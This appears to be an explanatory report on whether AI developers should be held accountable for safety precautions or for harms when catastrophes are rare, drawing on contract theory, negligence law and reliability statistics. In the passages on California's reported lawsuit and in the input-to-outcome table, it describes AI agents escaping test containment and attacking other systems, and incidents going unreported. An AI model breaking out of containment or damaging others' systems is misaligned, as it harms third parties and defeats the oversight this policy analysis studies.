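# Input-based and outcome-based accountability for AI safety when harms are rare

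## Inputs, outcomes and what can be verified

Input-based accountability rewards or penalizes a company for what it does to prevent harm, while outcome-based accountability does so according to whether harm occurs. For example, the law can fine a hotel that has no sprinklers, or it can wait until there is a fire and make the owner pay for the damage. Similarly, a regulator can require the developer of an advanced AI model to test it for dangerous abilities before release, or a court can make the developer pay anyone the model injures. Insurers and business customers can write either kind of term into a contract.

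An input is something the developer does or spends to reduce risk, such as a test, a security control or a review. An input with prescribed steps is a procedure. An outcome is what happens as a result, especially whether anyone is harmed. These terms are unrelated to "process supervision", which trains AI models by rewarding the steps of their reasoning and not only the final answer.

### Principals, agents and moral hazard

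Economists treat the problem as one between a principal, who wants something done, and an agent, who does it and knows more about how it went. Rasmusen (2005), in *Moral Hazard*, lists insurers and policyholders, employers and workers, and even society and its criminals among the pairs that fit. Here the principal is the regulator, insurer or customer, and the agent is the developer. (An "AI agent" is something else: software that carries out tasks with little human direction.)

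Moral hazard is the temptation to take too little care when care requires time or money, goes unseen and partly benefits others. The term comes from insurance, where a householder with full theft cover has less reason to buy a good lock. An AI developer meets all three conditions. Weeks of safety testing delay a launch, and customers notice the launch date but cannot see most of the testing. If the testing prevents a disaster, much of the benefit goes to people who never bought the product.

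*Pay For Performance and Beyond*, Holmström's Nobel lecture (2016), sets out the standard model. The agent chooses a level of effort *e* that the principal cannot see. The principal sees only a result *x*, and in the simplest version *x* = *e* + ε, where ε stands for everything outside the agent's control. "Effort" covers any service that is a burden for the agent to provide, so it can represent the care a developer takes. An insurance deductible is an incentive tied to the result. The insurer never learns whether the customer locked the door, but the customer has to bear part of the loss if a burglar gets in.

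What a principal gains depends on what it can tie pay to, as a numerical example from Rasmusen shows. An employer who can see a worker's effort and tie pay to it pays about 37 for output worth about 57 and keeps about 20. If pay can depend on neither effort nor output, the worker has no reason to work, the employer has no reason to pay, and the gain of 20 is lost. If the employer can see output, and output depends only on effort, paying for the right output is enough to get the effort. This is harder when luck also affects output, because a bad result no longer proves that the worker slacked. Safety is one of these harder cases, because a developer can be careless for years without an accident or have one in its first month despite being careful.

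### Knowing and proving

A principal who sees what the agent did may still be unable to act on it. Rasmusen notes that an employer can know that a worker's slacking hurts output but have no way to prove it in court. A court also could not enforce a promise to pay a barber $50 for an especially good haircut and $10 for any other. Economists therefore distinguish what is observable, meaning that the parties know it, from what is verifiable, meaning that someone can prove it to a court, auditor or arbitrator.

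*A Characterization of Verifiability and Observability in Contracts* (Dimitri, 2018) argues that a court verifying a contract must justify its verdict as well as reach the right one. In its example, two people agree that one will pay the other if it rains. The court hears that the streets were wet, that almost everybody was wet, and that there was thunder and some sunlight. It should conclude that it rained, but not on the basis of the sunlight. It should also be able to reject a claim that a merely humid day counts as rain. In the paper's formal model, the parties can correctly observe their contract even if they have overlooked some of the situations that could arise. The court must consider every situation that can arise and none that can't. That standard would be hard to meet for a judge deciding whether a developer tested "adequately" for hacking ability, because the judge would need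 a good idea of the ways such a test can mislead.

Paying for monitoring can change what is verifiable. Dimitri counts hidden effort as verifiable if some monitoring device could in principle reveal it to a court, however expensive the device. Most economists call it unverifiable when no such device is available. A tamper-proof log of every safety test, held by an outside auditor, is such a device. Until such a log exists, only the developer knows which tests it ran.

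Theorists have also looked for ways to get parties to reveal facts that a court cannot verify. *Incomplete Contracts and Control* (Hart, 2017) describes one for a coal mine whose costs are known to the mine and its customer, a power plant, but cannot be established in court. The mine's manager announces a cost. The plant may challenge it by naming a lower one. The manager then pays a large fine to a third party and is offered a price halfway between the two figures for supplying the coal. Accepting exposes the announcement as a lie, because the sale would lose money at the announced cost, and the plant collects the fine. If the manager refuses, the plant pays a fine instead. In theory, both sides therefore do best by being honest. Hart knows of no contract that uses such a mechanism, and it requires a challenger who already knows the truth, which an AI regulator seldom does.

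In November 2026 California sued OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, over a July incident in which AI agents the company was testing attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that, according to the state's filing, OpenAI acknowledged to investigators more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of AI agents during testing, and had publicly disclosed 27. If the filing is right, the public count left out about two thirds of them. Developers do not always know about such incidents either. According to the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, OpenAI says it learned of the loss of control only when Hugging Face reported the attack, days later. In Boone's *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging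 Face hack* (2026), a company spokesperson said that the suit appears to single out OpenAI over a problem every major laboratory has identified, and that the company has since published detailed technical and independent reports.

### From input to outcome

A principal could attach consequences at several points between spending on safety and a disaster. The disaster might be, for example, AI agents breaking out of an isolated test environment and damaging other people's systems.

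| Point on the range | Example | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Resources | The developer devotes a share of its staff and computing power to containment | Whether anyone used them well |
| Test performed | An outside team spends two weeks trying to break out of the environment | How hard the team tried |
| Test result | The team gets out in 2 of 50 attempts | Whether real conditions resemble the test |
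| Near miss | An AI agent gets out, and staff stop it before it does damage | How close it came to serious harm |
| Catastrophe | An AI agent shuts down the computers of several hospitals | Whether carelessness or bad luck was to blame |

The developer controls its spending almost completely, and evidence about that spending is available every quarter. The public cares about what happens in hospitals, but evidence about that may never appear. When it does, it partly reflects luck and comes too late to help the patients.

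Michael Raith, an economist who has modelled the choice between paying for inputs and paying for outputs, points out that the two words are relative labels. A test result is an outcome compared with a safety budget, but an input compared with a disaster. Two people who agree that a regulator should "judge developers by results" may therefore mean different things, such as a score on a containment test and the absence of break-ins. A developer could raise its score by fixing only the weaknesses the test covers, which would do little to prevent break-ins. It is clearest to keep "outcome" for actual harm and to call test results and near misses by their own names.

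### Input duties and outcome liability

*Economic Analysis of the General Structure of the Law* (Shavell, 2003) sorts legal rules by when they apply. The state can intervene before an act, as when it denies a company authority to operate a nuclear power plant. It can penalise an act whether or not harm follows, as in Shavell's example of a hotel without sprinklers. Or it can act only after harm occurs, as tort law (the law of compensation for civil wrongs) generally does.

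An input duty is a legal or contractual obligation to take a stated precaution, and a developer can breach it even if nobody is harmed. Most of the requirements in recent statutes on the most advanced AI models are input duties. Outcome liability is payment or punishment that only actual harm can trigger. Shavell groups contract law with the methods that wait for harm, because he counts the breach itself as the harm. In this report, a contract clause that requires a security test every quarter is an input duty, because the customer can complain of a missed test even if no intruder has got in. The clause has practical force if the parties have agreed on a payment for missed tests.

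Shavell gives two main reasons for the law to wait until harm occurs. First, most dangerous behaviour injures nobody, so a system that pursued all of it would face, on his rough guess, at least a thousand times as many cases as tort law does. Second, courts often cannot tell which behaviour is dangerous until it hurts someone, while the people engaged in it may already know. The case for acting earlier is stronger when the state knows more than those people do, as with an insecticide that only the government knows to be carcinogenic. It is also stronger when the possible damage far exceeds what the responsible party owns, or when victims would struggle to trace their injuries to a source. Shavell calls much of this discussion conjectural, and it is more an attempt to make sense of existing law than a test of it.

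His argument about caseload is much weaker for advanced AI, because few companies train the most capable models and inspecting them is far less work than policing every driver on the road. The argument from knowledge still applies, because the developer usually understands its own models better than any official does.

### Negligence as a mixed form

Negligence, the most familiar rule for accidents, combines the two approaches. It is the branch of tort law that makes people pay for harm they cause through carelessness. According to *Negligence Liability for AI Developers* (Choi, 2024), a victim has to prove that the developer owed a duty of care and breached it, that the breach caused the harm, and that there was a real injury. A driver who runs a red light and hits nobody may get a traffic citation, which enforces an input duty, but has not committed negligence.

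A negligence claim therefore requires harm, but the developer's precautions determine whether it is liable. If two developers skip the same important test, one may be lucky and never face a claim, while the other's model injures someone and the missing test becomes central to the trial. A more careful developer that runs the test and takes all other reasonable care owes nothing, even if its model injures someone. Under strict liability, the pure form of outcome liability, that developer would also have to pay.

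The standard is what a reasonably prudent AI developer would have done. Choi writes that ignorance of a commonly used technique is no excuse and that following industry habits is not always enough, but that developers need not adopt cutting-edge research that is not yet established in practice. Input duties can also affect this judgment. Breaking a safety statute can by itself establish carelessness in some well-defined situations, while complying with official standards is persuasive but not conclusive evidence of care. The developer can also argue that the omitted precaution would not have prevented the injury.

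Choi points out that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology concedes in its risk framework that there is no consensus on robust and verifiable ways to measure AI risk. He leans towards judging developers by the established customs of their field, as courts judge doctors, because practices change too fast for a single standard of reasonableness. A proposal on The ALI Adviser, a website of the American Law Institute, would ease the victim's burden of proof. If an AI system injured someone by doing something that would be a crime or a deliberate wrong if a human did it, such as theft or deceit, the victim could put the case to a jury without further evidence of carelessness. The injury would then serve as evidence about the inputs, which would help a plaintiff who cannot see what the company did internally.

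Tech Justice Law (2026), a legal organisation, announced three new suits against OpenAI in October 2026, alleging negligence that led to the death of a 15-year-old and to mental health harms. California's suit over the Hugging Face attack relies instead on public nuisance and unfair competition law. The state's Attorney General is asking the court to make OpenAI change how it works, pay civil penalties and surrender profits. Although the attack prompted the case, much of what the state is asking for concerns inputs.

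### When harm is rare

Here, a harm is rare when few or no cases of it occur in the period over which a principal judges a developer. Serious car crashes are rare for any one driver, but an insurer with a million drivers sees enough of them to learn a good deal about what careful driving looks like. There are too few developers of advanced AI to compare in this way. If a company had a 1% chance of a catastrophe each year, it would have about a 95% chance of going five years without one.

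In those 95 cases no victim sues, no court examines the precautions, and outcome liability has influenced the developer, if at all, only through fear of what might have happened. An input duty can be enforced in every one of those years. But it binds the developer only to the precautions the principal wrote down, which may be the wrong ones. Holmström's informativeness principle is the natural place to begin in deciding when accountability should rest on inputs, on outcomes, or on both. It holds that a piece of evidence should count if it adds information about what the agent did.

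## The informativeness principle: which evidence should count

Holmström proved in *Moral hazard and observability* (1979) that noise alone is never a reason to ignore evidence about how carefully someone has worked, such as the imperfect evidence gathered by supervisors, cost accountants and claims inspectors. Pay based on a noisy report depends partly on chance, which most people dislike, but using any informative signal can still make both sides better off if it costs nothing to obtain and use. Shavell independently reached the same result in *Risk Sharing and Incentives in the Principal and Agent Relationship* (1979), and the Nobel Prize's *Popular information* credits both economists. Holmström also proved the converse, that a signal that adds no new information has no value.

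### How pay should follow the evidence

In the standard model of hidden effort, applied here to AI, a customer is the principal and the developer of an AI system is the agent. The developer's level of care is *a*, and the burden of that care in effort and delay is *V(a)*. Both parties then see the outcome *x*, which is the system's value to the customer after any harm, and a signal *y*, such as an auditor's report. Each depends partly on care and partly on luck. The probability of a particular combination of *x* and *y* when care is *a* is *f(x, y | a)*. Before any of this happens, the parties sign a contract *s(x, y)* that sets the developer's pay for every combination.

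The developer gets utility *U(s)* from its pay. It is risk-averse, meaning that each extra dollar adds less utility than the one before, so it prefers a certain $100,000 to an even chance of $50,000 or $150,000. The customer is risk-neutral and cares only about the average of *x* − *s*. (Holmström's article also allows for a risk-averse principal, which makes the formula slightly longer.)

If the customer could see *a*, it would offer a flat fee on condition that the developer took the agreed care. When the customer can't see it, pay has to depend on the evidence. That makes pay uncertain, so the developer will want a higher average fee. The customer therefore looks for the contract that produces the care it wants with the least uncertainty in pay. The contract must be good enough for the developer to accept, and it must make that level of care the developer's own best choice after signing.

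To find the best contract, consider paying one more dollar after one particular combination of *x* and *y*. On average this costs the customer *f*, because the dollar falls due only when that combination occurs. It gives the developer *U′(s)*, the utility of one extra dollar, with the same probability, which makes the contract easier to accept. It also affects the incentive to take care. Let *fₐ* be the change in the probability *f* when care rises slightly. If *fₐ* is positive, a more careful developer collects the dollar more often, so the dollar encourages care. If *fₐ* is negative, the dollar discourages it. Finally, let λ be what it is worth to the customer to make the contract one unit of utility more attractive, and μ what it is worth to strengthen the incentive by one unit. In the best contract, the cost of the dollar equals its benefits:

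f = λ · U′(s) · f + μ · U′(s) · fₐ

Dividing both sides by *U′(s) · f* gives Holmström's condition:

1/U′(s(x, y)) = λ + μ · fₐ(x, y | a) / f(x, y | a)

The left side is the number of dollars it takes to raise the developer's utility by one unit. That number grows as pay grows, so pay rises and falls with the right side. Because λ and μ are constants, all the variation in pay comes from *fₐ/f*, the proportional change in the probability of this evidence when the developer takes slightly more care. (The variance of *fₐ/f* is the Fisher information, a measure of how precisely a signal reveals care.) Holmström proved that μ is positive whenever care is costly, so the developer receives a bonus for evidence that care makes more likely and a penalty for evidence that care makes less likely. If the developer has only two levels of care, *fₐ/f* becomes 1 minus a likelihood ratio, which is the probability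 of the evidence under low care divided by its probability under high care.

Holmström remarks in his Nobel lecture that this result is odd. The customer designed the contract so that the developer would take care, and can work out that it did, yet pay still varies as if the customer were trying to infer what the developer did. A careful developer that has bad luck loses money even though nobody doubts its care. But if customers forgave every developer they believed had been careful, developers would have no reason to take care.

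### Evidence that adds nothing

The signal *y* is worthless exactly when the probability splits into two parts, only one of which involves care:

f(x, y | a) = g(x, y) · h(x | a)

In that case *fₐ/f* depends on *x* alone, so the best contract does too. Statisticians call *x* a sufficient statistic for *a*, because someone who knows *x* learns nothing more about *a* from *y*. Jiang's teaching slides, *Module 3*, give the example of a signal that is *x* plus random noise. A newspaper's rough estimate of a loss that accountants have already measured would be such a signal. Making pay depend on it would add risk without adding any incentive.

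When the probability does not split this way, a small change to the contract shows that *y* has value. Suppose a contract ignores *y*, and the customer then raises pay a little when *y* is favourable and lowers it a little when *y* is unfavourable, keeping the average the same. If the change is small enough, the added risk barely affects the developer, but its incentive to take care grows in proportion to the change. The customer can use the stronger incentive to reduce a larger risk elsewhere in the contract. Holmström showed that, under mild conditions, even a pass mark, which sorts *y* into just two categories, improves on a contract that ignores *y*, although it discards some of the information. Legal duties generally work this way, since a developer has either met or breached them.

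The condition also implies that the penalty for a disaster should not depend on its size if precautions affect only its probability. Suppose a householder's precautions affect whether a burglar gets in but not how much he takes. A risk-neutral insurer should then charge a fixed deductible for any break-in and cover the rest of the loss, however large, because the break-in is evidence of carelessness and the value of the stolen goods adds no further evidence. Similarly, if a developer's precautions affect only whether an AI agent escapes from a test environment, the penalty should be the same whether the escape costs $1 million or $1 billion. Size becomes informative if precautions can also limit the damage, for example by allowing the developer to shut the agent down quickly. Courts that award damages equal to the harm also aim to compensate victims, which this model does not consider.

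Evidence about luck can count as much as evidence about care. In one of Holmström's examples, a repairman maintains a machine that has one component he cannot control. If an inspection can establish which part failed, the best contract pays him more when it was that component. Other agents' performance can also help, because it reveals conditions they all faced. OpenAI's response to California's lawsuit, that every major laboratory has identified the same problem, is partly an argument of this kind. It is persuasive only if the other laboratories were careful, since shared carelessness would produce the same pattern as shared bad luck. Holmström adds that comparing agents who work together can damage cooperation or encourage collusion. Developers who share safety research would have less reason to do so if their penalties depended on who had the worst outcomes.

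### An audit and an accident

Now let *y* be an audit that reveals care perfectly. The customer can pay the flat fee if the developer passes and much less if it fails. A careful developer always passes, so it bears no risk, and no further evidence can improve the contract. Given the audit result, whether harm occurs is only luck. Payment therefore doesn't depend on the outcome, even though the contract's purpose was to prevent harm. How much the public cares about a fact doesn't affect whether it is useful evidence about the developer.

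Real audits make mistakes. Suppose an audit passes 90% of careful developers and fails 90% of careless ones, and its mistakes are unrelated to the harm. Harm occurs in 1% of years if the developer is careful and in 5% if it is careless. If the customer could see care directly, a careful developer would work for a flat $100,000, of which about $10,000 covers the cost of being careful. If the developer's utility is twice the square root of its pay in thousands of dollars, Holmström's condition gives the following contract.

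| Audit | Harm | Probability if careful | Probability if careless | Likelihood ratio (careless ÷ careful) | Pay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pass | No | 89.1% | 9.5% | 0.11 | $101,060 |
| Pass | Yes | 0.9% | 0.5% | 0.56 | $100,530 |
| Fail | No | 9.9% | 85.5% | 8.6 | $91,140 |
| Fail | Yes | 0.1% | 4.5% | 45 | $54,580 |

The audit result and the occurrence of harm both affect pay, but by different amounts. Harm takes about $500 off the fee of a developer that passed its audit and about $37,000 off the fee of one that failed. In both cases harm makes the evidence about five times less favourable, but the likelihood ratio of carelessness to care is so small after a pass that it remains small when multiplied by five. Passing the audit and then causing harm is still evidence of care, because that combination is nearly twice as common among careful developers as among careless ones. Negligence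 law has a similar effect.

Making pay depend on harm as well as the audit saves the customer only about $5 a year. Under this contract, a careful developer receives $100,030 on average, including $30 to compensate it for risk. If pay depended on the audit alone, that compensation would be $35. If harm were a hundred times rarer at both levels of care, the saving would fall to about six cents. The audit is worth far more to the customer. Without it, and if the developer could lose only its fee, the customer would have to promise about $156,000 for a year without harm and nothing for a year with harm to make care worthwhile for the developer.

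Holmström says explicitly that the theorem shows only that informative evidence has some value when it is free, not how much. So it cannot by itself justify ignoring outcomes. Someone who wants to hold developers accountable for inputs alone needs a further premise. Establishing and arguing over the outcome may cost more than the $5 it saves. A cap on penalties may prevent the outcome from changing anything. Or developers may respond by gaming the record, for example by hiding incidents, a possibility the model rules out by assuming that both parties see *x*. Each of these premises can also count against an input. Audits are expensive, and a developer may have specific knowledge, meaning knowledge it can't easily convey, of which precautions work, and so may see that the audit is checking the wrong ones.

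### Developers who could bear the whole loss

Monitoring has value in this model because the agent dislikes risk. Harris and Raviv (1979), in *Optimal Incentive Contracts with Imperfect Information*, showed that nobody gains from monitoring a risk-neutral agent. Their proof replaces any contract based on both the outcome and direct observation of the agent's action with one in which the agent keeps the entire outcome and pays the principal a fixed sum, equal to what the principal would have received on average. The principal gets that sum for certain. The agent bears every consequence of its choice, so it takes whatever care is worth taking, and because it is risk-neutral it does not mind the uncertainty.

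For small losses this is a reasonable description of a large AI company. It can refund a customer for a faulty product without much concern for the risk, and if the refunds covered the losses, a regulator would gain little by checking how the company tests for such faults. The argument fails for a catastrophe because it depends on the agent being able to pay, and the damages could be many times what the developer owns. Harris and Raviv also found that a risk-averse agent's contract should depend on its action whenever the principal can observe the action but not the luck. That result is more relevant to severe harms, because a company whose survival is at stake has good reason to be risk-averse.

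### Penalties that have reached their limit

The 1979 theorem assumes that the principal can always adjust pay in response to a signal, but pay cannot be cut once it has reached its minimum. *The Informativeness Principle Under Limited Liability* (Chaigneau, Edmans and Gottlieb, 2014) studies a risk-neutral agent who chooses between high and low effort and whose pay cannot fall below zero. The cheapest contract pays the agent only after the results that point most strongly to high effort, and nothing otherwise. An extra signal therefore has value if and only if it changes the likelihood ratio at those results. A signal that is informative only about other results is worthless, because pay after those results is already zero and cannot be cut.

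In their numerical example, high effort raises the chance of good output from one quarter to two thirds. After poor output, one reading of the signal is three times as likely under low effort as under high effort, and the other is one and a half times as likely. A judge trying to establish what the agent did would want to know which reading occurred, but the reading doesn't affect the contract because the agent receives nothing after poor output anyway. After good output, there is pay to adjust, but the two readings have the same likelihood ratio.

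Risk neutrality isn't essential to this result. Chaigneau, Edmans and Gottlieb (2021), in *How Should Performance Signals Affect Contracts?*, found the same pattern for a risk-averse manager whose effort can take any level. Pay is zero below a threshold, so the signal can't reduce it further there, but the signal can still change the threshold.

If a catastrophe has already bankrupted the developer, an inquiry into whether carelessness or bad luck was to blame cannot change what the developer loses. Chaigneau and colleagues make the same point about a manager whose firm suffers a catastrophe and who loses both job and pay whether careless or unlucky. This is a problem for Holmström's suggestion that a principal could save money by gathering extra evidence only when the outcome was bad, which is how many accident inquiries work. Other developers may still learn from an inquiry how to avoid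 a repeat. An inquiry can also affect the penalty when the harm is smaller, as in the attack on Hugging Face, which came nowhere near exhausting OpenAI's assets.

Audits before a disaster avoid this problem because in a year without harm the developer still has its fee, its customers and its permission to operate, and it can lose any of them if it fails an audit. If the developer in the worked example were risk-neutral and could lose no more than its fee, the cheapest contract would pay it only when it passed the audit and no harm occurred, so both kinds of evidence would still count. A limit on what the developer can lose is the departure from the 1979 model that most clearly applies to catastrophic harm, and it favours evidence that arrives while the developer still has something to lose.

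More precise evidence can also have very little value. *The Value of Informativeness for Contracting* (Chaigneau, Edmans and Gottlieb, 2014) models a risk-neutral agent who receives a bonus that starts once a performance measure passes a target. If the target is so high that the agent needs both hard work and good luck to reach it, a more precise measure reduces the role of luck and so makes hard work less likely to earn the bonus. The weaker incentive offsets some of the benefit of better measurement, and in the extreme case nearly all of it. A regulator that improves an audit may therefore need to change the pass mark as well.

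### Evidence about the wrong temptation

In his proof, Holmström considers only whether the agent would gain from taking slightly less care, but the choices that matter most may be much larger. Chaigneau, Edmans and Gottlieb (2019), in *The Informativeness Principle Without the First-Order Approach*, describe an agent who can invest in a sound project, shirk, or put the firm's money into a project that suits the agent's own research interests and will probably fail. Recording hours in the office would reveal shirking, but it is useless if the agent is tempted by the pet project, because the agent will come in every day to work on it. A targeted audit of where the money went would detect both shirking and the pet project.

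This fits AI developers well. A log of hours spent on safety testing would show whether a company had cut its testing programme by a tenth, but not whether it had decided to give a new model broad internet access or to test the model only in ways it was sure to pass. If those decisions create most of the danger, the log has no value in the contract, even though it is informative about care. The regulator needs to work out what a careless developer would most like to do and look for evidence of that.

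Care may also consist of several tasks, only some of which can be measured. Holmström considers an agent who divides time between a task that the principal can measure perfectly and one that it can measure only badly. Rewarding the first task fully draws time away from the second, so the principal should reward it less than it would if it were the only task. If the two tasks compete directly for the same hours, both are essential and the second cannot be measured, the best reward for either is zero, and the principal relies on the work the agent will do without an incentive. He suggests that something like this contributed to BP's oil spill in the Gulf of Mexico, because the company pushed its exploration arm for measurable results at the expense of safety work, which was harder to monitor. Similarly, a developer that must complete 200 listed tests before each release could take staff away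 from looking for unlisted dangers.

### Measures the developer can shape

In all these models the developer chooses what to do, and the evidence then follows partly by chance. A more recent version of the theory lets the agent fine-tune the joint probabilities of all the measures, including those not in the contract. Good test results are then weak evidence of care itself, because the agent can arrange them. The best contract varies pay as if the principal were trying to infer the outcome it values rather than the agent's action. A measure is useful only if it improves that inference, so if the contract can depend on the outcome itself, every other measure is redundant.

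That reverses the conclusion about the perfect audit, where the outcome was the redundant evidence. Which conclusion is closer to the truth depends on who controls the measures. Developers design many of their own safety tests, choose what to log and decide when to stop testing, so they can shape much of what a regulator sees. They have less control over an outside team that arrives unannounced and chooses its own methods.

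Even if a developer had complete control over its test results, a regulator would not be justified in relying on outcomes alone, because a catastrophe is a poor basis for a contract. It may happen after the contract has ended, and the developer may be unable to pay for it. Other measures then become useful again, to the extent that they help predict the catastrophe. On this version of the theory, a regulator choosing between a record of hours spent on containment and the result of a realistic attempt to break out should prefer the result, even if the hours are easier to verify.

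## How much a record without disasters proves, and whether large penalties can make up for it

Most years end without a catastrophe, so anyone who judges a developer by catastrophes has to decide what an uneventful year proves. Suppose that taking care costs a developer $100 million a year and cuts the yearly chance of a catastrophe from 1% to 0.1%. These numbers are invented because nobody knows the real ones for any AI company. They probably make learning from outcomes look easier than it is, since 1% a year is a high risk of catastrophe and a tenfold reduction is a large effect. Suppose also that the risk stays the same from year to year and that each year's outcome is independent of the others.

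### Ten clean years

A regulator with no idea whether the developer is careful starts at even odds. A careful developer gets through a year without a catastrophe with probability 0.999, and a careless one with probability 0.99. The likelihood ratio is 0.999/0.99, so each clean year multiplies the odds on care by about 1.009. After ten clean years the regulator has

odds on care = (0.999 / 0.99)^10 ≈ 1.095

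or a probability of about 52%. A decade of waiting has taught it almost nothing, because a careless developer also had a 90% chance of a clean decade. To reach odds of 20 to 1 the regulator would need ln 20 / ln(0.999/0.99), or about 331 clean years.

A catastrophe is much stronger evidence than a clean year. It is ten times as likely if the developer is careless, so a single one raises the probability of carelessness from 50% to 91%, and it would take about 254 clean years to bring that back to 50%. The result still depends on what the regulator believed beforehand. If it believed that nine in ten developers are careful, one catastrophe raises the probability of carelessness only to about 53%.

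A clean record is good evidence against recklessness. A developer with a 20% chance of causing a catastrophe each year would have only an 11% chance of a clean decade, so after ten clean years, an observer who began with even odds that the developer was reckless or careful should be about 90% confident that it was careful. But the record does not distinguish an annual risk of 1% from one of 0.1%, a difference that matters a great deal when the harm is catastrophic.

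Combining the records of several companies helps a little. If ten developers all took the same level of care and each had ten clean years, the regulator could treat them as one developer with a hundred clean years, and a regulator who started at even odds would move to 71%. But this conclusion applies to the industry as a whole and would not reveal which companies were relying on luck.

A regulator who isn't comparing two specific probabilities can use the rule of three. If an event has not happened in *n* independent trials, its probability per trial is below about 3/*n*, with 95% confidence. This is because an event with probability *p* has a (1 − *p*)^*n* chance of never happening in *n* trials, which is roughly e^(−*np*) and drops to 5% when *np* is about 3. After ten years without a disaster, the upper limit on the yearly risk is therefore about 30% (the exact figure is 26%, since the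 approximation is rough for small *n*). Lowering the limit to 1% takes about 300 years without a disaster, and lowering it to 0.1% takes about 3,000.

Counting in smaller units doesn't lower this limit. Ten years contain about 3,650 days, so the rule puts the risk per day below about 1 in 1,200. Over the 365 days of the next year, that adds up to the same 30% limit. The same applies to heavy use of an AI model. A billion conversations without a catastrophe put the risk per conversation below 3 in a billion, but over another billion conversations that limit still allows an average of three catastrophes.

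### A thousand years of outcomes

Fisher information, the variance of *fₐ/f* in Holmström's condition, puts a number on how much one year's outcome reveals about care. Let *p(a)* be the chance of harm in a year when the level of care is *a*, and *p′(a)* the change in that chance when care rises slightly. In a year with harm, *fₐ/f* equals *p′/p*. In a year without harm it equals −*p′*/(1 − *p*). These average out to zero, so the variance is the average of their squares:

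I(a) = p · (p′/p)² + (1 − p) · (p′/(1 − p))² = p′(a)² / (p(1 − p))

The amount of information depends on how care affects the risk. A simple assumption is that each extra unit of care cuts the risk by the same proportion, so that *p* = *p₀* · exp(−*a*). One unit of care then divides the risk by about 2.7, and reducing it from 0.01 to 0.001 takes about 2.3 units. Under this assumption *p′* = −*p*, and the information is *p*/(1 − *p*), which is almost equal to *p* when the harm is rare. At *p* = 0.001, a year's outcome contains about 0.001 units of information.

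Now suppose an auditor estimates *a* with a normally distributed error whose variance is 1. The information in the estimate is the reciprocal of the variance, also 1. Information from independent observations adds up, so this single audit provides about as much as a thousand years of outcomes. The audit need not be very accurate to do this, since a typical error of one unit means misjudging the risk by a factor of nearly three. If the regulator set the pass mark halfway between the careful and the careless developer, the audit would misclassify about one developer in eight.

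Almost all the information in outcomes comes from the rare year with harm. At *p* = 0.001, that year contributes about 0.001 to the total, while all the years without harm together contribute about 0.000001. The record also becomes less useful as developers become safer. At *p* = 0.01, the audit would provide only as much information as about a hundred years of outcomes.

The comparison assumes that the auditor's errors are random. Averaging the results of ten audits won't help if the auditor overlooks the same danger every time. Outcome records avoid this problem because a catastrophe counts as harm whether or not anyone thought to test for its cause. The figure of a thousand years therefore applies only to an audit that measures the right thing, but imprecisely.

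### Heart attacks in two hospitals

Medicine offers a more realistic comparison, because doctors often know which treatments work and hospitals record both treatments and deaths. *Detecting differences in quality of care* (Mant and Hicks, 1995) calculates how long it would take to tell apart two hypothetical British hospitals that each treat 450 heart attack patients a year. Hospital A uses none of the treatments that had reduced deaths in clinical trials, such as aspirin and clot-dissolving drugs, and 30% of its patients die. If hospital B used all of them on every suitable patient, about 14% would die. The table shows how much data is needed for an 80% chance of detecting a difference at the usual 5% significance level.

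| Deaths at hospital B | Use of proven treatments at B | Deaths data needed | Treatment data needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 29% | About 6% | 73 years | 4 months |
| 25% | 31% | 3 years | 27 patients per hospital (about 3 weeks) |
| 21% | About 56% | 1 year | 12 patients per hospital (under 2 weeks) |

Although death is not rare in these hospitals, it takes 73 years of data on deaths to detect a fall in the death rate from 30% to 29%, which would save one patient in every hundred. Data on treatment can reveal an improvement in care sooner, because the improvement changes treatment rates much more than death rates. For example, some patients at hospital B get the proven treatments, compared with none at hospital A.

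The setup favours treatment data in one respect, since a hospital that uses none of the treatments is the easiest kind to detect. It favours deaths data in others, because the two hospitals have identical patients and diagnose them identically, which is never true of real hospitals, and because Mant and Hicks say they probably exaggerated how many lives the treatments save. They also point out that staff at a hospital with a poor treatment record know what to fix, while those at a hospital with a high death rate must first find the cause.

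Their calculation depends on earlier trials that had shown the treatments to work. Mant and Hicks write that monitoring treatment is inappropriate without such evidence, and that it misses things like the skill of the team that responds to cardiac arrests. Nobody can run a similar trial for AI, in which half the developers take a precaution and researchers count the catastrophes. An AI regulator can hope to learn from records of precautions as quickly as hospitals learn from records of treatment, but it will therefore seldom be as sure as a cardiologist that it is recording the right things.

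### Software that must almost never fail

Engineers met the same difficulty when they began to use software to control aircraft. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, mention a common requirement for civil airliners of less than one catastrophic failure per billion hours of operation. Even at that rate, a single critical system would have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft over 30 years, and each aircraft has many critical systems.

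Testing cannot establish that software has only a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight. Butler and Finelli's *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* calculates that testers would wait an average of about 1.14 million years for such a system to fail once on one computer, or 114 years on 10,000 computers. One failure would be too few for a reliable estimate, and testers can rarely afford more than ten copies of such expensive systems.

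Fixing bugs as they appear doesn't make the method workable. Butler and Finelli took data from an experiment in which the chance of failure per input fell from 98% after programmers removed the first bug to less than 0.1% after they removed the sixth. If that trend continued, the programmers would have to remove 23 bugs to meet the aviation standard, and finding the last one would take about 340,000 years. For the six programs in the experiment, the equivalent figures ranged from 45,000 to 680,000 years. Littlewood and Strigini explain that progress slows because faults that cause frequent failures show up early, leaving those that seldom cause any. In one set of large systems, about a third of the faults each produced an error only about once in 5,000 years of running. An AI developer that repairs its models after each incident faces the same pattern, since the first incidents will tend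 to come from the most common problems.

Littlewood and Strigini also work out what an observer should believe after a run of good luck. If someone begins with no relevant knowledge and sees a system run for *t₀* hours without failing, the chance that it will run for another *t* hours is

t₀ / (t₀ + t)

After a period without failure, the system has an even chance of running that long again without one. By the same reasoning, ten years without an AI catastrophe would justify only even odds on another ten. Someone who wants to be confident that a system will run for a million hours without failure, but will test it for only a thousand, must essentially have believed that it would before the test began.

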